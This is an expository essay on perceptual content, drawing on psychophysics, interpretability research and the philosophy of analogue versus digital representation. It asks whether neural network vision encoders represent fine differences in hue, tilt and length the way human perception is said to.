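# Fine-grained analogue content in the visual representations of neural networks

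## Background: perceptual content, discrimination thresholds and vision models

Perceptual content is the way a perceptual state represents the world as being, for example that a line is tilted 30 degrees or that a surface is a particular red. Human perceptual content seems to be fine-grained, meaning that it captures smaller differences than people have words or concepts for. Many philosophers also hold that this detail is in analogue form, so that the perceptual state varies gradually with what it represents. Neural networks that process images also respond to small differences in colour, length and angle. Whether they represent those differences in a comparable way is a question for philosophy of mind, psychophysics (the measurement of how perception depends on physical stimuli) and interpretability research (the study of the internal workings of trained networks).

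A shopper comparing two paint chips in nearly identical reds side by side sees at once that one is slightly more orange, but would call both "red" and has no separate name for either. If one chip then falls into a pile of similar ones, the shopper may be unable to pick it out, an example from Mandik's *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (2011). Mandik cites estimates that people can discriminate around ten million colours and that English has eleven basic colour words. Pitch shows a similar gap. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but can tell many thousands apart.

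The philosopher Diana Raffman used cases like this to argue that experience contains more than concepts capture. If having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognise it again, the shopper has no concept of this exact red, yet seems to have seen it. Mandik rejects the assumption that the two reds produce different experiences when each is seen on its own. In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) similarly argues that people may have only a hundred or so distinct responses to single surfaces, plus a separate ability to register that two adjacent surfaces differ. In support, Papineau points out that most observers can reliably match only a few dozen colours when the samples come one after the other.

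This dispute is about conscious experience, but the question of what it takes to represent the difference between the two reds also applies to neural networks, whether or not they are conscious. If both chips are in one picture, the network might register only the edge between them, much as Papineau proposes for people. If the chips are in separate pictures that the network processes separately, any difference has to show up between its two responses. An experimenter can use either set-up, but they test different things.

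### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, such as a certain shade of red, from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries the content. The vehicle might be a firing rate in a brain or a vector of activations (an ordered list of numbers) in a neural network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) hold in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a vehicle also has the function of encoding its content and so of driving appropriate behaviour. On this view, an internal state that merely correlates with red does not represent red.

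The vehicle of a representation, meaning the state or object that carries its content, can be more or less fine-grained than the content itself. A label that reads "hue 27.413 degrees" has very fine-grained content, but its vehicle is a string of separate symbols. The mercury in a thermometer moves continuously, but for a nurse who checks only whether it has passed a line, it represents only fever or no fever. An analogue vehicle varies in step with what it represents, so similar reds have similar vehicles. Philosophers disagree about what more an analogue representation needs.

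Interpretability research tends to blur the distinction by using the word "feature" for both sides of it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. One, on circuits in image classifiers, uses "features" both for the parts of the network that weights connect and for things in the picture, such as dogs' heads. The other, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), considers three working definitions and leans towards the one that defines a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Its example is a curve detector, which is part of the network rather than a property of the input.

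Recent usage has moved inside the network without becoming uniform. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of thing that researchers call features:

- single neurons
- directions in activation space, the space in which every possible vector of activations is a point
- entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions
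- components of circuits

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

This ambiguity is a real problem for claims about fine-grained content. A report that a network has a continuous feature for hue could mean that hue itself varies continuously, which nobody doubts. It could also mean that some internal quantity varies continuously with hue, which an experiment can check, or that the network represents each slightly different hue as different, which is a much stronger claim.

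Finding a vehicle also leaves open what its content is. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, gives the example of the primary visual cortex, which responds strongly when a person looks at a photograph on a screen. That response alone doesn't show whether the area detects images on screens, scenes, or edges and patches of colour. Neuroscientists narrow the options by breaking the stimulus down and varying its parts. The paint chips need the same care. If one is also slightly darker, a network that responds differently to the two may be tracking lightness rather than hue.

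### How psychophysics measures discrimination

When an experimenter asks people whether two colours look different, their answers depend partly on how cautious they are. Psychophysicists therefore prefer a forced choice, in which the observer has to pick an option on every trial, even when guessing. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, showed eight participants three blob-shaped objects at a time, two of one colour and one of another, and asked for the odd one out. Someone who sees no difference will still be right a third of the time. As the odd colour moves away from the other two, the share of correct answers rises towards 100 percent.

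The psychometric function relates the size of the difference to the share of correct answers. The discrimination threshold, or just noticeable difference, is the difference at which this function reaches a success rate that the experimenter has chosen. Hong and colleagues chose 66.7 percent for a task with three options, while 75 percent is common for tasks with two. Both figures lie halfway between guessing and perfect performance.

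Nothing special happens at the threshold itself. Olkkonen and Allred (2014), in *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context*, asked eight observers which of two patches looked bluer and fitted their answers with a curve of the form

P(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ).

P is the probability of choosing the test patch, x is its hue, μ is the hue at which the observer chooses it half the time, and σ is the spread of the judgments. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. They took the distance between the 50 and 75 percent points as the threshold, which for this curve is about 0.67σ. If σ is 3 degrees of hue, the threshold is about 2 degrees. If they had used the 84 percent point instead of the 75 percent point, the same answers would have given a threshold of 3 degrees. A difference of 1 degree, which is below both thresholds, still raises the probability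 of choosing the test patch from 50 to about 63 percent. A threshold is thus partly a convention, which is a philosophical problem for anyone who wants to use thresholds to decide when two contents are the same.

Olkkonen and Allred also tested memory, and found that a two-second delay between the patches raised thresholds by a factor of 1.6 on average. This is some evidence against Papineau's view. Colour varies along three dimensions, so if the same factor held along each of them, the number of distinguishable shades would fall roughly fourfold, from a million to about 250,000, which is far more than a few dozen. The extrapolation is crude, because the experiment used three greens that the observers saw repeatedly, and comparing two patches is easier than searching a pile. Still, the result suggests that a good deal of detail about a single shade survives a short wait.

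Hong and colleagues found that thresholds vary across colour space, with the smallest near the grey of the background and larger ones further out. The colours at threshold around each reference formed a rough ellipse whose long axis tended to point towards the grey. Mapping a single plane of colours took about 6,000 trials per person, and another 6,000 to check the result, because performance depends on the position of both the reference and the comparison. Their model assumes that each colour produces a noisy internal value and that an observer shown three stimuli picks the one whose value is furthest from the other two. They note that a high threshold may come from more noise or from an internal signal that changes less with colour, and that their model does not commit them to either explanation.

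For many magnitudes, such as weight, brightness and the intensity of sound, thresholds follow a simple rule. Weber's law states that the threshold grows in proportion to the magnitude:

ΔI = k × I,

where I is the starting magnitude, ΔI the threshold and k a constant. Suppose k is 0.02 for the length of lines. A person can then just distinguish a line of 100 millimetres from one of 102, but a line of 200 millimetres needs a partner of 204. The 2 millimetres that were just visible on the short line fall below threshold on the long one. The law is an approximation that fails near the limits of perception, and it does not hold for the wavelength of light, so it does not predict how far apart the two reds must be.

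### What a vision model is

An image enters a network as numbers. A colour image usually has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The two paint chips might be recorded as (200, 40, 35) and (200, 44, 35). The difference between them is present in the input, so what matters is how the network processes it.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. In a convolutional network, a unit takes a weighted average over a small region of the previous layer. Further steps set low values to zero and pool neighbouring units, so later units cover more of the image in less spatial detail. As Poldrack explains, three things characterise any such network: its architecture, an objective function that scores its performance, and a learning rule that adjusts the network to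 improve the score.

A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches, and the network turns each patch into a vector. Every layer then has two steps. In the attention step, each patch's vector takes in information from the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. In the second step a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each vector separately. Barez and colleagues describe transformers in general with an equation that leaves out some rescaling:

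h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)).

In this equation, h(ℓ) is the set of vectors that leave layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the set of vectors after that layer's attention step. Because each layer adds to what it receives, a colour difference from an early layer can persist to the last layer, although later additions may be large enough to obscure it.

A vision encoder is a network, of either design, that turns an image into vectors for other systems to use. The vector for an image or a patch is called an embedding. If an encoder's embeddings have 768 numbers, each image is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the distance between two points is one rough measure of how differently the encoder treats the two images.

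Training strongly influences which differences reach the embedding. A network trained on labels learns to sort photographs into categories, often 1,000 of them, and a slight change in the red of a car does not change the correct category. Self-supervised training uses no labels. One family of methods rewards similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same photograph. The alterations usually include random shifts in colour, so this objective discourages keeping the exact shade. Another family hides parts of the image and rewards the network for filling them in, a task for which the exact shade is useful. Training on paired text, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP (2021), pulls the embedding of an image towards the embedding of its caption, and captions are seldom more specific about colour than "red". However, an encoder's objective alone does not show how fine-grained its embeddings are,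 because a network may keep detail that its training rewarded neither keeping nor discarding.

Encoders also supply the visual input of multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. In a common design, a small connecting network converts the encoder's patch vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model generates text from both kinds of vector. If such a model receives a picture of the two chips and answers that they are the same colour, the encoder or the connecting network may have lost the difference, or the difference may have reached the language model without affecting the answer.

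To find out where information is present, researchers use probes. A probe is a small model that learns to read a property from the activations of a network whose own weights stay fixed. For a continuous property such as hue, a linear probe computes

ŷ = Wh + b,

where h is the vector of activations, ŷ the estimated hue, and W and b are what the probe learns. A probe that recovers the hue of new images to within 2 degrees shows that the activations carry the information at that grain or finer. Failure is harder to interpret, since the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. Success has its own pitfalls. Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, and recommend comparing its score with that of a probe trained on random labels. They also stress that later layers may never use what a probe can read.

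### What to ask about the two reds

With these tools, the case of the paint chips yields three questions about a network.

Internal noise limits how finely human observers can discriminate between images. A standard encoder returns the same vector every time it processes the same image, and slightly different vectors for almost any two different images. By that measure alone, its discrimination would be almost unlimitedly fine. It has a threshold only once a researcher adds noise, sets a rule for what counts as a difference, or looks at the answers of a larger system that includes the encoder.

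A low discrimination threshold does not show whether a network represents hue in analogue form. The network's vectors for two similar reds might lie close together on a smooth path along which hue changes, or the network might sort hues into many narrow bins, with no tendency for neighbouring bins to have similar vectors. Both arrangements could produce the same score on a discrimination test.

To test whether the system uses the difference between two reds, a researcher can replace the vector for one with the vector for the other and see whether any output changes. If none ever does, the network does not use the difference, even though the researcher's probe can detect it. On Williams and colleagues' account of representation, the difference would then not be part of what the network represents.

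## What makes a representation analogue

A network might tell similar reds apart with a smooth path of vectors or with a set of narrow bins whose vectors are unrelated. Only the path sounds analogue, but philosophers have defined the term in conflicting ways, so a clock, brain or computer can count as analogue on one definition and not on another. *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (Beck 2023) sorts dozens of competing accounts into three families. One ties analogue representation to continuity, another to limits on how exactly anyone can copy or read a representation, and the third to mirroring, a correspondence in structure between the representation and what it represents.

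### Continuity, copying and mirroring

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) gives the classic account of analogue representation in terms of continuity. As Lewis describes it in *Analog and Digital* (1971), an analogue scheme is dense, meaning that between any two different marks there could be a third that would stand for a value in between. The height of mercury in a thermometer fits this description. In a digital scheme, one can in principle determine exactly which marks are copies of each other and which number each represents.

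John Haugeland (1981) looked instead at what people can do with a representation. Lavagnino's *Digital and Analog Texts* explains that, for Haugeland, a digital device works with a closed set of distinct tokens and can therefore copy its data perfectly. An analogue device loses a little with every copy, as happens when a photocopy is itself photocopied. Beck gives the example of recording someone's height by marking a rope. The mark might be accurate to a centimetre or a millimetre, but it is never exact. Christopher Peacocke's account of analogue content is of the same kind, since it depends on what perceivers can recognise.

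On the mirroring conception, a representation is analogue if it varies along with the thing it represents. The psychologist Roger Shepard described mental images in these terms in 1978. To separate this idea from the other two, Beck considers a clock whose hands advance in discrete steps. The angle of the hour hand mirrors the time, so the clock is analogue in the mirroring sense. But its hands don't move continuously, and anyone can read or copy their position exactly, so it isn't analogue in the other two senses.

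Lewis had already used similar cases against Goodman. An electrical analogue computer may take in the number 137 as a resistance of 137 ohms. The operator might set this resistance by sliding a contact along a wire or by turning a switch that adds fixed one-ohm resistors. Engineers would call the computer analogue either way, although the switch has a finite number of positions. Lewis also describes a device that multiplies numbers by letting material drain between containers, which remains an analogue computer even if the material is one-gram metal pellets. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, points to historical analogue computers that worked in discrete steps, and concludes that the received view linking analogue computation to continuity is wrong.

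These cases are good evidence of how engineers use the word "analogue". They also matter for vision networks, because a digital computer stores only finitely many values. If analogue representation required continuity, no network running on a digital computer could have it.

Mirroring needs a more exact definition, since almost any two things correspond in some way. Maley, in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* (2023), considers a proposal by Andrew Lee, Joshua Myers and Gabriel Rabin that the right relation is an isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves structure. But a watch whose second hand ticks has only 60 positions for that hand, and a minute contains far more than 60 instants. Maley therefore uses a homomorphism, which preserves structure but allows many values to share one representation. For a thermometer that maps each temperature t to a height m(t), the condition is that

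if m(t₁) < m(t₂), then t₁ < t₂.

A taller column in a thermometer always means a higher temperature, but the temperature can rise without the column getting taller if the rise is smaller than the thermometer's resolution, the smallest difference it can represent.

An analogue representation can have very coarse resolution. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley imagines a shop's conveyor belt with two kinds of detector. One registers an item when it breaks a light beam, and the other when it comes within a set distance of a sensor. Both have only two states, but the distance sensor is a limiting case of analogue representation, because it tracks a magnitude that a better sensor could represent in finer steps. The light-beam detector tracks no such magnitude. The narrow bins for hue fail to be analogue because their vectors have no order, not because the bins are discrete.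 If neighbouring bins had similar vectors, they would represent colour in steps, as a stepped clock represents time, and would count as analogue.

### Information and degrees

Fred Dretske used "analogue" and "digital" for a different distinction, based on how specific a signal is. His definition relies on one piece of information being nested in another. Quilty-Dunn explains in *Perceptual Pluralism* that this happens when the meanings of words or the laws of nature guarantee that the first is true if the second is. For example, the information that a chip is red is nested in the information that it is a particular shade of red. A signal carries the information that the chip is red in digital form if it carries nothing about the chip beyond what is nested in its being red. If it also carries more, such as the exact shade, it carries the information that the chip is red in analogue form.

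The word "red" on a label is therefore digital in Dretske's sense, and a photograph of the chip is analogue. But a label giving the chip's exact hue in digits also carries, in analogue form, the information that the chip is red. Dretske's distinction is useful for describing an image classifier, which starts with pixel values that contain the exact red of a car and ends with the label "car", but it does not show whether any state in between mirrors hue.

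On other accounts, a representation can be more or less analogue. Kulvicki (2015) argues in *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle* that analogue representations support open-ended searches for content across levels of abstraction. For example, someone looking at a graph of the day's temperature can check whether it rose, roughly how far it rose, or what it was at noon. For Lee, Myers and Rabin, how analogue a representation is depends on how close it is to an isomorphism. A mapping with one error is almost analogue, and a second error makes it slightly less so.

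Beck objects that Lee and colleagues rely on intuitions about invented representational systems and do not show that their graded notion explains anything in the psychology of perception. Beck prefers a sharp distinction for human perception, but also holds that "analog" can be made precise in several ways and that the choice should depend on what needs explaining. For trained networks, a graded notion looks more useful. A network might preserve the order of hues around most of the colour circle but scramble it in one stretch that was rare in its training images. Calling the whole representation digital because of that stretch would ignore most of its structure.

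### From Weber's law to analogue vehicles

We cannot tell by introspection whether the brain uses analogue vehicles, so Beck argues from behaviour, starting with Weber's law. Under this law, how easily we can tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. It applies to length, duration and numbers above three.

Suppose the brain represents length by a noisy firing rate that increases with length. A 40-inch line often produces 40 spikes per second, sometimes 39 or 41, and less often 38 or 42. A 39-inch line produces almost the same spread of rates, so people will often confuse the two. The rates for a 20-inch line barely overlap with those for a 40-inch line, so people rarely confuse them. Weber's law holds exactly only if the noise grows with the rate or the rate follows the logarithm of length.

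Now suppose that the brain used binary strings instead, and that noise flipped digits at random.

| Length in inches | Binary string | Digits that differ from the string for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 101000 | 0 |
| 41 | 101001 | 1 |
| 39 | 100111 | 4 |
| 32 | 100000 | 1 |
| 8 | 001000 | 1 |

In binary, turning 40 into 39 takes four digit flips, while turning it into 32 takes one. If each digit had a 5 percent chance of flipping, 40 would turn into 32 about 6,900 times as often as into 39. A brain that stored lengths in binary would also mistake a 40-inch line for an 8-inch line as often as for a 41-inch line. People don't make such errors, and Beck concludes that the vehicles of magnitude perception are analogue in the mirroring sense.

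The argument from Weber's law to analogue representation is an inference to the best explanation, and Beck accepts that it falls short of proof. A digital system could also obey Weber's law, but only if its noise disturbed the last digits much more than the first, flipped several digits together whenever that led to a neighbouring number, and produced larger errors for larger numbers. Beck calls such assumptions ad hoc. A defender of digital representation could instead change the code, for example by representing 40 as a row of 40 ones, so that near misses would be the most common errors. But the code would then be analogue, because the number of ones would rise with the quantity represented, as the number of pellets does in Lewis's machine.

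Beck's argument assumes that noise acts on the vehicles themselves, but a more serious alternative is that the noise arises elsewhere. If the eye sent a slightly noisy signal and a later stage recorded it exactly in binary, the errors would still be near misses. Weber's law would then be evidence only of an analogue vehicle somewhere in the visual system, which is less than Beck wants to show.

Floating-point storage offers another rival explanation of Weber's law. Computers usually store fractional numbers as a fixed number of significant digits with a scale factor, so the gaps between storable values widen as the numbers grow. In bfloat16, a format common in machine learning, neighbouring values are 0.5 apart between 64 and 128 and 1 apart between 128 and 256. This produces a rough version of Weber's law, and the explanation isn't ad hoc, because engineers chose the scheme to cover a wide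 range of values with few bits. It doesn't explain human behaviour well, because rounding alone makes two values either identical or different, whereas human accuracy falls off gradually. But a network's thresholds could grow with magnitude because of its number format, even if its vehicles aren't analogue.

The argument does not apply directly to the two reds, since wavelength discrimination does not follow Weber's law, but part of it still applies. People confuse similar reds far more often than they confuse red with green, and a noisy vehicle that mirrors hue would explain this too. This inference matters less for networks, because researchers can record the activations and check whether they vary in step with hue.

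### Is all perception analogue?

Beck claims only that the perception of magnitudes often has analogue vehicles. Several philosophers, including Dretske, Tyler Burge and Ned Block, have made the stronger claim that perception as a whole has an iconic, or picture-like, format and that this distinguishes it from thought, whose format is more like language.

Quilty-Dunn uses a photograph of Bob Dylan in a checkered shirt to illustrate two typical features of icons. Parts of the photograph correspond to parts of the scene, and each part represents several properties at once. The patch for the collar represents its shape, texture and shade together. In the sentence "Bob Dylan is wearing a checkered shirt", the word "checkered" represents the pattern without representing the shirt's shape or location. A representation can be analogue without being iconic. For example, a firing rate that mirrors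 the number of dots in a display does not represent where any of them are.

Some perceptual states seem to be iconic. In an experiment by Dan Ariely (2001), people saw up to 16 circles of different sizes. They could not tell whether a test circle had been in the set, but could judge better than chance whether it was larger or smaller than the set's average. The visual system must have processed all the circles in some form, and Quilty-Dunn argues that an icon explains this better than a separate symbol for each circle.

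Other experiments suggest that perception uses symbols. Robert Gordon and David Irwin (2000) briefly showed people words such as "apple" and "bread" inside moving objects, and later showed a picture in one of them. People responded faster when the picture matched the word that had appeared in the same object. A printed word and a picture of an apple share no visual features, so the information stored about the object must have represented the category without its appearance. Quilty-Dunn concludes that perception uses both iconic and symbolic formats, a view called perceptual pluralism. Supporters of a purely iconic view could reply that the category belongs to thought, and that vision only tracked the object. The experiment is better evidence about the format of the stored information than about whether that information belongs to perception.

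In *Mapping the Visual Icon*, Clarke (2021) disputes that vision is picture-like even at its earliest stage, before attention settles on particular objects. When people see a blue T, a green X and a red O for about a fifth of a second while attending to something else, they regularly report wrong combinations, such as a blue O, and do so much more often than they report colours that were not in the display. These mistakes would be hard to explain if early vision represented colour and shape together, as a photograph does. They are more likely between objects that are close together, which suggests that early vision keeps track of where each feature is.

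Clarke proposes that early vision uses analogue maps, with a separate map for each kind of feature. Positions on the map mirror positions in the scene, and the value at each position mirrors the feature there, much as a map of the United States can shade each state according to its number of cases of a disease. The main alternative is a digital map, which marks each position with a symbol meaning "red here". Clarke accepts that the mistaken combinations of features are not evidence for one kind of map over the other.

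In a convolutional network, each filter produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. If each activation rises and falls with the redness of its region, and later layers respond to the size of the activation, the grid fits Clarke's description of an analogue map. If later layers respond only to whether each activation exceeds a threshold, the grid works more like a digital map.

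*Analog and Digital Representation Reconsidered*, a 2026 conference abstract, extends this idea by treating format as a property of parts of a network. An analogue representation is a node or small group of nodes whose quantitative state tracks a value. A digital representation is a larger structure whose organisation determines what combinations of tokens mean. Interface nodes translate between the two. The proposal concerns human cognition, but it would suit a multimodal model in which an encoder mirrors hue and a language model answers with the word "red". It still defines the analogue parts by a version of mirroring, so it needs the same evidence as the other mirroring accounts.

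### The objection that computers are digital

Vision networks normally run on digital computers, which store each activation as a string of binary digits. Activations are therefore digital on the first two conceptions, because they have finitely many possible values and the computer can copy them perfectly. The hand of a stepped clock likewise has finitely many positions, which can be copied perfectly. Neither property settles whether an activation mirrors anything.

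The objection also has some force against mirroring. Lewis describes a computer that represents numbers by 36 voltages, reading each positive voltage as 1 and each negative voltage as 0. We can define a physical quantity that always equals the number these digits represent, and so increases when the number does. Lewis still counts the computer as digital, because he holds that analogue representation requires a magnitude that is basic in physics, or nearly so, and this one takes a lot of arithmetic to define. Maley similarly notes that the numeral 34 on a display is no bigger than the numeral 33. By these standards, a computer's memory cells do not mirror hue, because a block of cells holding 0.8 need not contain more of anything than one holding 0.4.

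Binary digits are only one level of description. The voltages and magnetic fields below them vary continuously. Lavagnino quotes an account of hard disks in which writing a 1 over a 0 leaves about 0.95, and writing a 1 over a 1 leaves 1.05. The disk's circuits read both as 1, although special equipment can distinguish them. The numbers that the digits encode are a level above, and the network's operations are defined on these numbers. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so doubling an activation doubles its contribution to the sum.

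Katz (2015), in *Analog representations and their users*, argues that the distinction between analogue and digital applies to a representational scheme together with its user. This offers a principled way to choose between levels. A clock face can be analogue for someone who estimates the exact angle of the hand and digital for someone who reads off whole minutes. The computer's memory stores and copies an activation as a string, while the next layer computes a result that depends on the activation's size. An activation that rises with the length of a line can therefore be analogue for the next layer and digital for the memory.

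Noise affects a network's activations differently from the bits that encode them. Adding a small random amount to an activation turns 0.5 into, say, 0.49 or 0.52, and the network will tend to confuse similar stimuli. Flipping a single bit in the usual 32-bit format can turn 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. By Beck's argument, the same network would count as analogue or digital depending on whether the noise acts on the activations or the bits.

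Someone who follows Lewis may answer that the network only simulates an analogue system. The difference between simulating such a system and being one matters for a theory that ties conscious perception to the physical magnitudes in a brain, but much less for explaining which reds a network confuses, since the same weights produce nearly the same outputs on different hardware.

### Patterns over many units

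An encoder's embedding consists of hundreds of activations, and hue or tilt may affect many of them at once. Maley argues that such patterns of activation can be analogue too. Philosophers call a representation structural when relations among its parts match relations among the things it represents, as on a map. Maley holds that structural and analogue representation are the same. A thermometer preserves the order of temperatures along one dimension. A greyscale photograph preserves the positions of points in two dimensions and the order of light levels at each point. Similarly, neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

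Embeddings differ from photographs in one respect. The order of the units in an embedding means nothing, since swapping two units along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Any mirroring must therefore lie in how the whole pattern of activations moves through activation space. Tilt shows how this can work. A unit that responds most strongly to lines at 30 degrees may respond equally to lines at 20 and 40 degrees, so its activation alone does not mirror tilt. Now take two units whose activations are

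cos(2θ) and sin(2θ),

where θ is the tilt of the line. Neither unit rises steadily with tilt, but the distance between the patterns for two tilts is 2|sin(θ₁ − θ₂)|. It is about 0.03 for lines 1 degree apart and 0.35 for lines 10 degrees apart, and reaches its maximum of 2 for lines at right angles. Lines at 179 degrees and 1 degree, which look almost the same, also get almost the same pattern.

This example goes slightly beyond Maley's definition, which relies on magnitudes having an order from less to more. Tilt and hue are circular, so a tilt of 179 degrees is not really more than a tilt of 1 degree. For such properties, the representation has to preserve which values are close to which.

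Mirroring also becomes too easy to find when a representation has hundreds of units. Maley imagines a thermometer that shows 0 °C as 12 centimetres, 1 °C as 44 and 2 °C as 5. The heights can be made to match the temperatures by inventing an order in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, but Maley rejects this because it is not the natural order of heights. Similarly, a flexible enough probe can learn a complicated function that puts an embedding's scrambled vectors in order of hue. Distances and weighted sums are better candidates for natural relations in a network, because its layers already compute weighted sums of activations.

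Even a natural correspondence may go unused. Maley discusses Marc Artiga's warning that the map-like layout of the visual cortex could be a by-product of saving energy during development, with no role in later processing. Similarly, neural networks almost always compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in an input's colour will produce a small change in the embedding whether or not the network has learned to use colour. Similar vectors for two nearly identical reds are therefore weak evidence of analogue representation. The evidence is stronger if the vectors keep hues in order over a wide range and later layers give different outputs depending on where a vector lies along that range.

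## When two fine-grained contents are the same

Similar reds may produce similar vectors in a network, but those vectors could represent either two different reds or the same red twice. Philosophers have discussed the human version of this question mostly in debates about whether perceptual content consists of concepts. If it does, two experiences of colour have the same content when they involve the same concepts, and perceptual content can be no finer-grained than the perceiver's concepts.

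### Shades, concepts and memory

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that we can tell apart many shades for which we have no concepts, so some of what we perceive must be nonconceptual. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had overlooked demonstrative concepts, which pick something out by pointing. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, explains that such a concept takes its meaning partly from the sample. Someone looking at a paint chip can think of its colour as "that shade", and the concept is then exactly as specific as the colour on view.

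McDowell also held that "that shade" expresses a genuine concept only if the ability to think about the shade outlasts the sample, at least briefly. Sean Kelly used this condition against him in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). Someone might always be able to tell two similar greens apart when they are side by side. But if an experimenter then shows one of them ten times, asking each time whether it is the colour that was on the left, the person might say yes five times and no five times. This person sees a difference between the greens but has no demonstrative concept of either. Kelly thinks such cases are common, but his argument requires only that they be possible, because McDowell held that perceptual content must be conceptual for experience to justify beliefs.

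Diana Raffman's argument, introduced earlier, is empirical. In Mandik's reconstruction, it assumes that two blues people can distinguish only side by side still produce different experiences when seen separately, and that anyone who had a concept of the first blue would remember it when the second appeared. Olkkonen and Allred's results suggest roughly how far apart such blues would be. If someone's threshold is 2 degrees of hue without a delay, a two-second delay would raise it to about 3.2 degrees, so two blues 2.5 degrees apart would fit Raffman's description.

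Both of Raffman's assumptions have critics. The philosopher Philippe Chuard imagines a woman who loses all memory of her own life but keeps her general knowledge. She can identify a triangle as a triangle, although she can't say whether she has seen it before, so having a concept does not strictly require re-identification. Mandik grants this but thinks that people tend to remember, for at least a few seconds, what they have conceptualised. Mandik mainly disputes the assumption about experience, arguing that each chip may look simply light blue on its own, while the pair looks like a light blue chip next to a darker one. The same chip would then look different alone and beside another, but context often changes how a colour looks, and can even make the same chip look grey or bright yellow.

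Kelly considers a similar reply, that the viewer has one experience of a difference rather than two different experiences, and admits being unsure how to answer it. So the memory arguments show that people discriminate shades more finely than they re-identify them, but not whether the extra detail belongs to the perception of each shade or to the comparison between them.

In *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, Kelly gives another argument that does not depend on memory. A white office wall partly in shadow looks the same white all over, yet the shadowed part also looks different from the rest. "That colour" picks out the same colour in both parts, so it misses a difference the viewer can see. A defender of conceptual content could add demonstratives for the lighting, but Kelly doubts that any list of the relevant features would be complete. Settegast defends McDowell by attributing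 the greater density of experience to what carries its content. On this view, experience and judgment share one kind of conceptual content, but a visual scene carries far more of it at once than a string of words can.

The argument from memory mostly does not apply to a network. A program can store the vector for an image and compare it exactly with the vector for the same image a year later. It could therefore re-identify the image at the encoder's finest grain, though few people would conclude that it had a concept of the shade. The argument from context is a bigger problem. If the same paint appears in shadow, the pixels change and so does the vector. Re-identifying the paint's colour, rather than the image, requires an encoder that separates colour from lighting.

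### Scenarios and strokes

Concepts at least have a well-known test of sameness, which Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, takes from Gottlob Frege. Two concepts differ if a rational person could believe something using one without believing it using the other. Someone can believe that a floor plan is square without believing that it is a regular diamond, so square and regular diamond are different concepts of the same shape. Peacocke points out that we can also see the shape in either way, depending on how we take its orientation. Two experiences can therefore differ in content even if they represent the same property.

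Peacocke's account of perceptual content in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) uses scenarios. As Beck explains, a scenario is a way of filling the space around the perceiver, with a hue, brightness, texture, orientation and so on at each point. The content of an experience is the set of scenarios that would make it accurate. When people take off their glasses, the set grows, because more arrangements of the scene are consistent with what they see. Two experiences have the same scenario content if exactly the same scenarios would make them accurate. But to work out which scenarios belong in the set, we need to know how finely the perceiver sees, and the usual evidence for that is which differences the perceiver can discriminate.

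In *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019), Peacocke added the recognisability condition, a test for whether perceptual content is analogue. Most people can recognise three vertical strokes as three just by looking. With 29 strokes they would have to count, and 28 would look no different. For Peacocke, the perception of three strokes therefore has digital content and the perception of 29 has analogue content. The perception of lengths, angles and durations also has analogue content, because their exact values are finer than anyone can recognise.

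Beck objects that recognisability comes in degrees. Above three items, people's ability to recognise a number by sight declines gradually, and in theory it never falls to chance. Beck quotes the psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, who say that, given enough trials, even a baby would do better than chance at seeing that 10,001 dots are more than 10,000. Whether the perception of seven strokes is analogue would then depend on how often we require people to be right, such as 51, 75 or 85 percent of the time.

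Beck solves this by looking at how recognisability changes along a scale. Content is analogue if recognisability changes gradually, as it does for length and for numbers above three. It is digital if recognisability stays the same, as it does from one to three strokes, or changes suddenly. Sudden changes occur in categorical perception, where people discriminate better across a category boundary than within one. For example, the sounds "da" and "ta" differ in how soon the voice starts after the tongue moves, and listeners notice a small change in this delay much more easily when it crosses the boundary between the two sounds. Beck argues that human perception falls into these patterns naturally, so nobody has to draw an arbitrary line between gradual and sudden.

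Beck connects the patterns with scenarios by suggesting that the content of seeing seven strokes might include scenarios with five to nine strokes, while the content of seeing 27 might include those with 20 to 34. The content is analogue because this range widens gradually as the number of strokes grows.

Beck's classification has a weakness that matters for networks. If a network represents tilt with the two units described earlier, cos(2θ) and sin(2θ), and each unit is equally noisy at every tilt, then its threshold is also the same at every tilt. By Beck's definition this pattern is static and the content digital, even though the vehicle is analogue and the network confuses neighbouring tilts just as people confuse neighbouring lengths. The classification also depends on the choice of scale. Under Weber's law, thresholds for length grow steadily in millimetres but are constant on a logarithmic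 scale, so the same data can look gradual or static. Beck could reply that length has a natural scale, on which one line is twice as long as another, but hue has no such scale.

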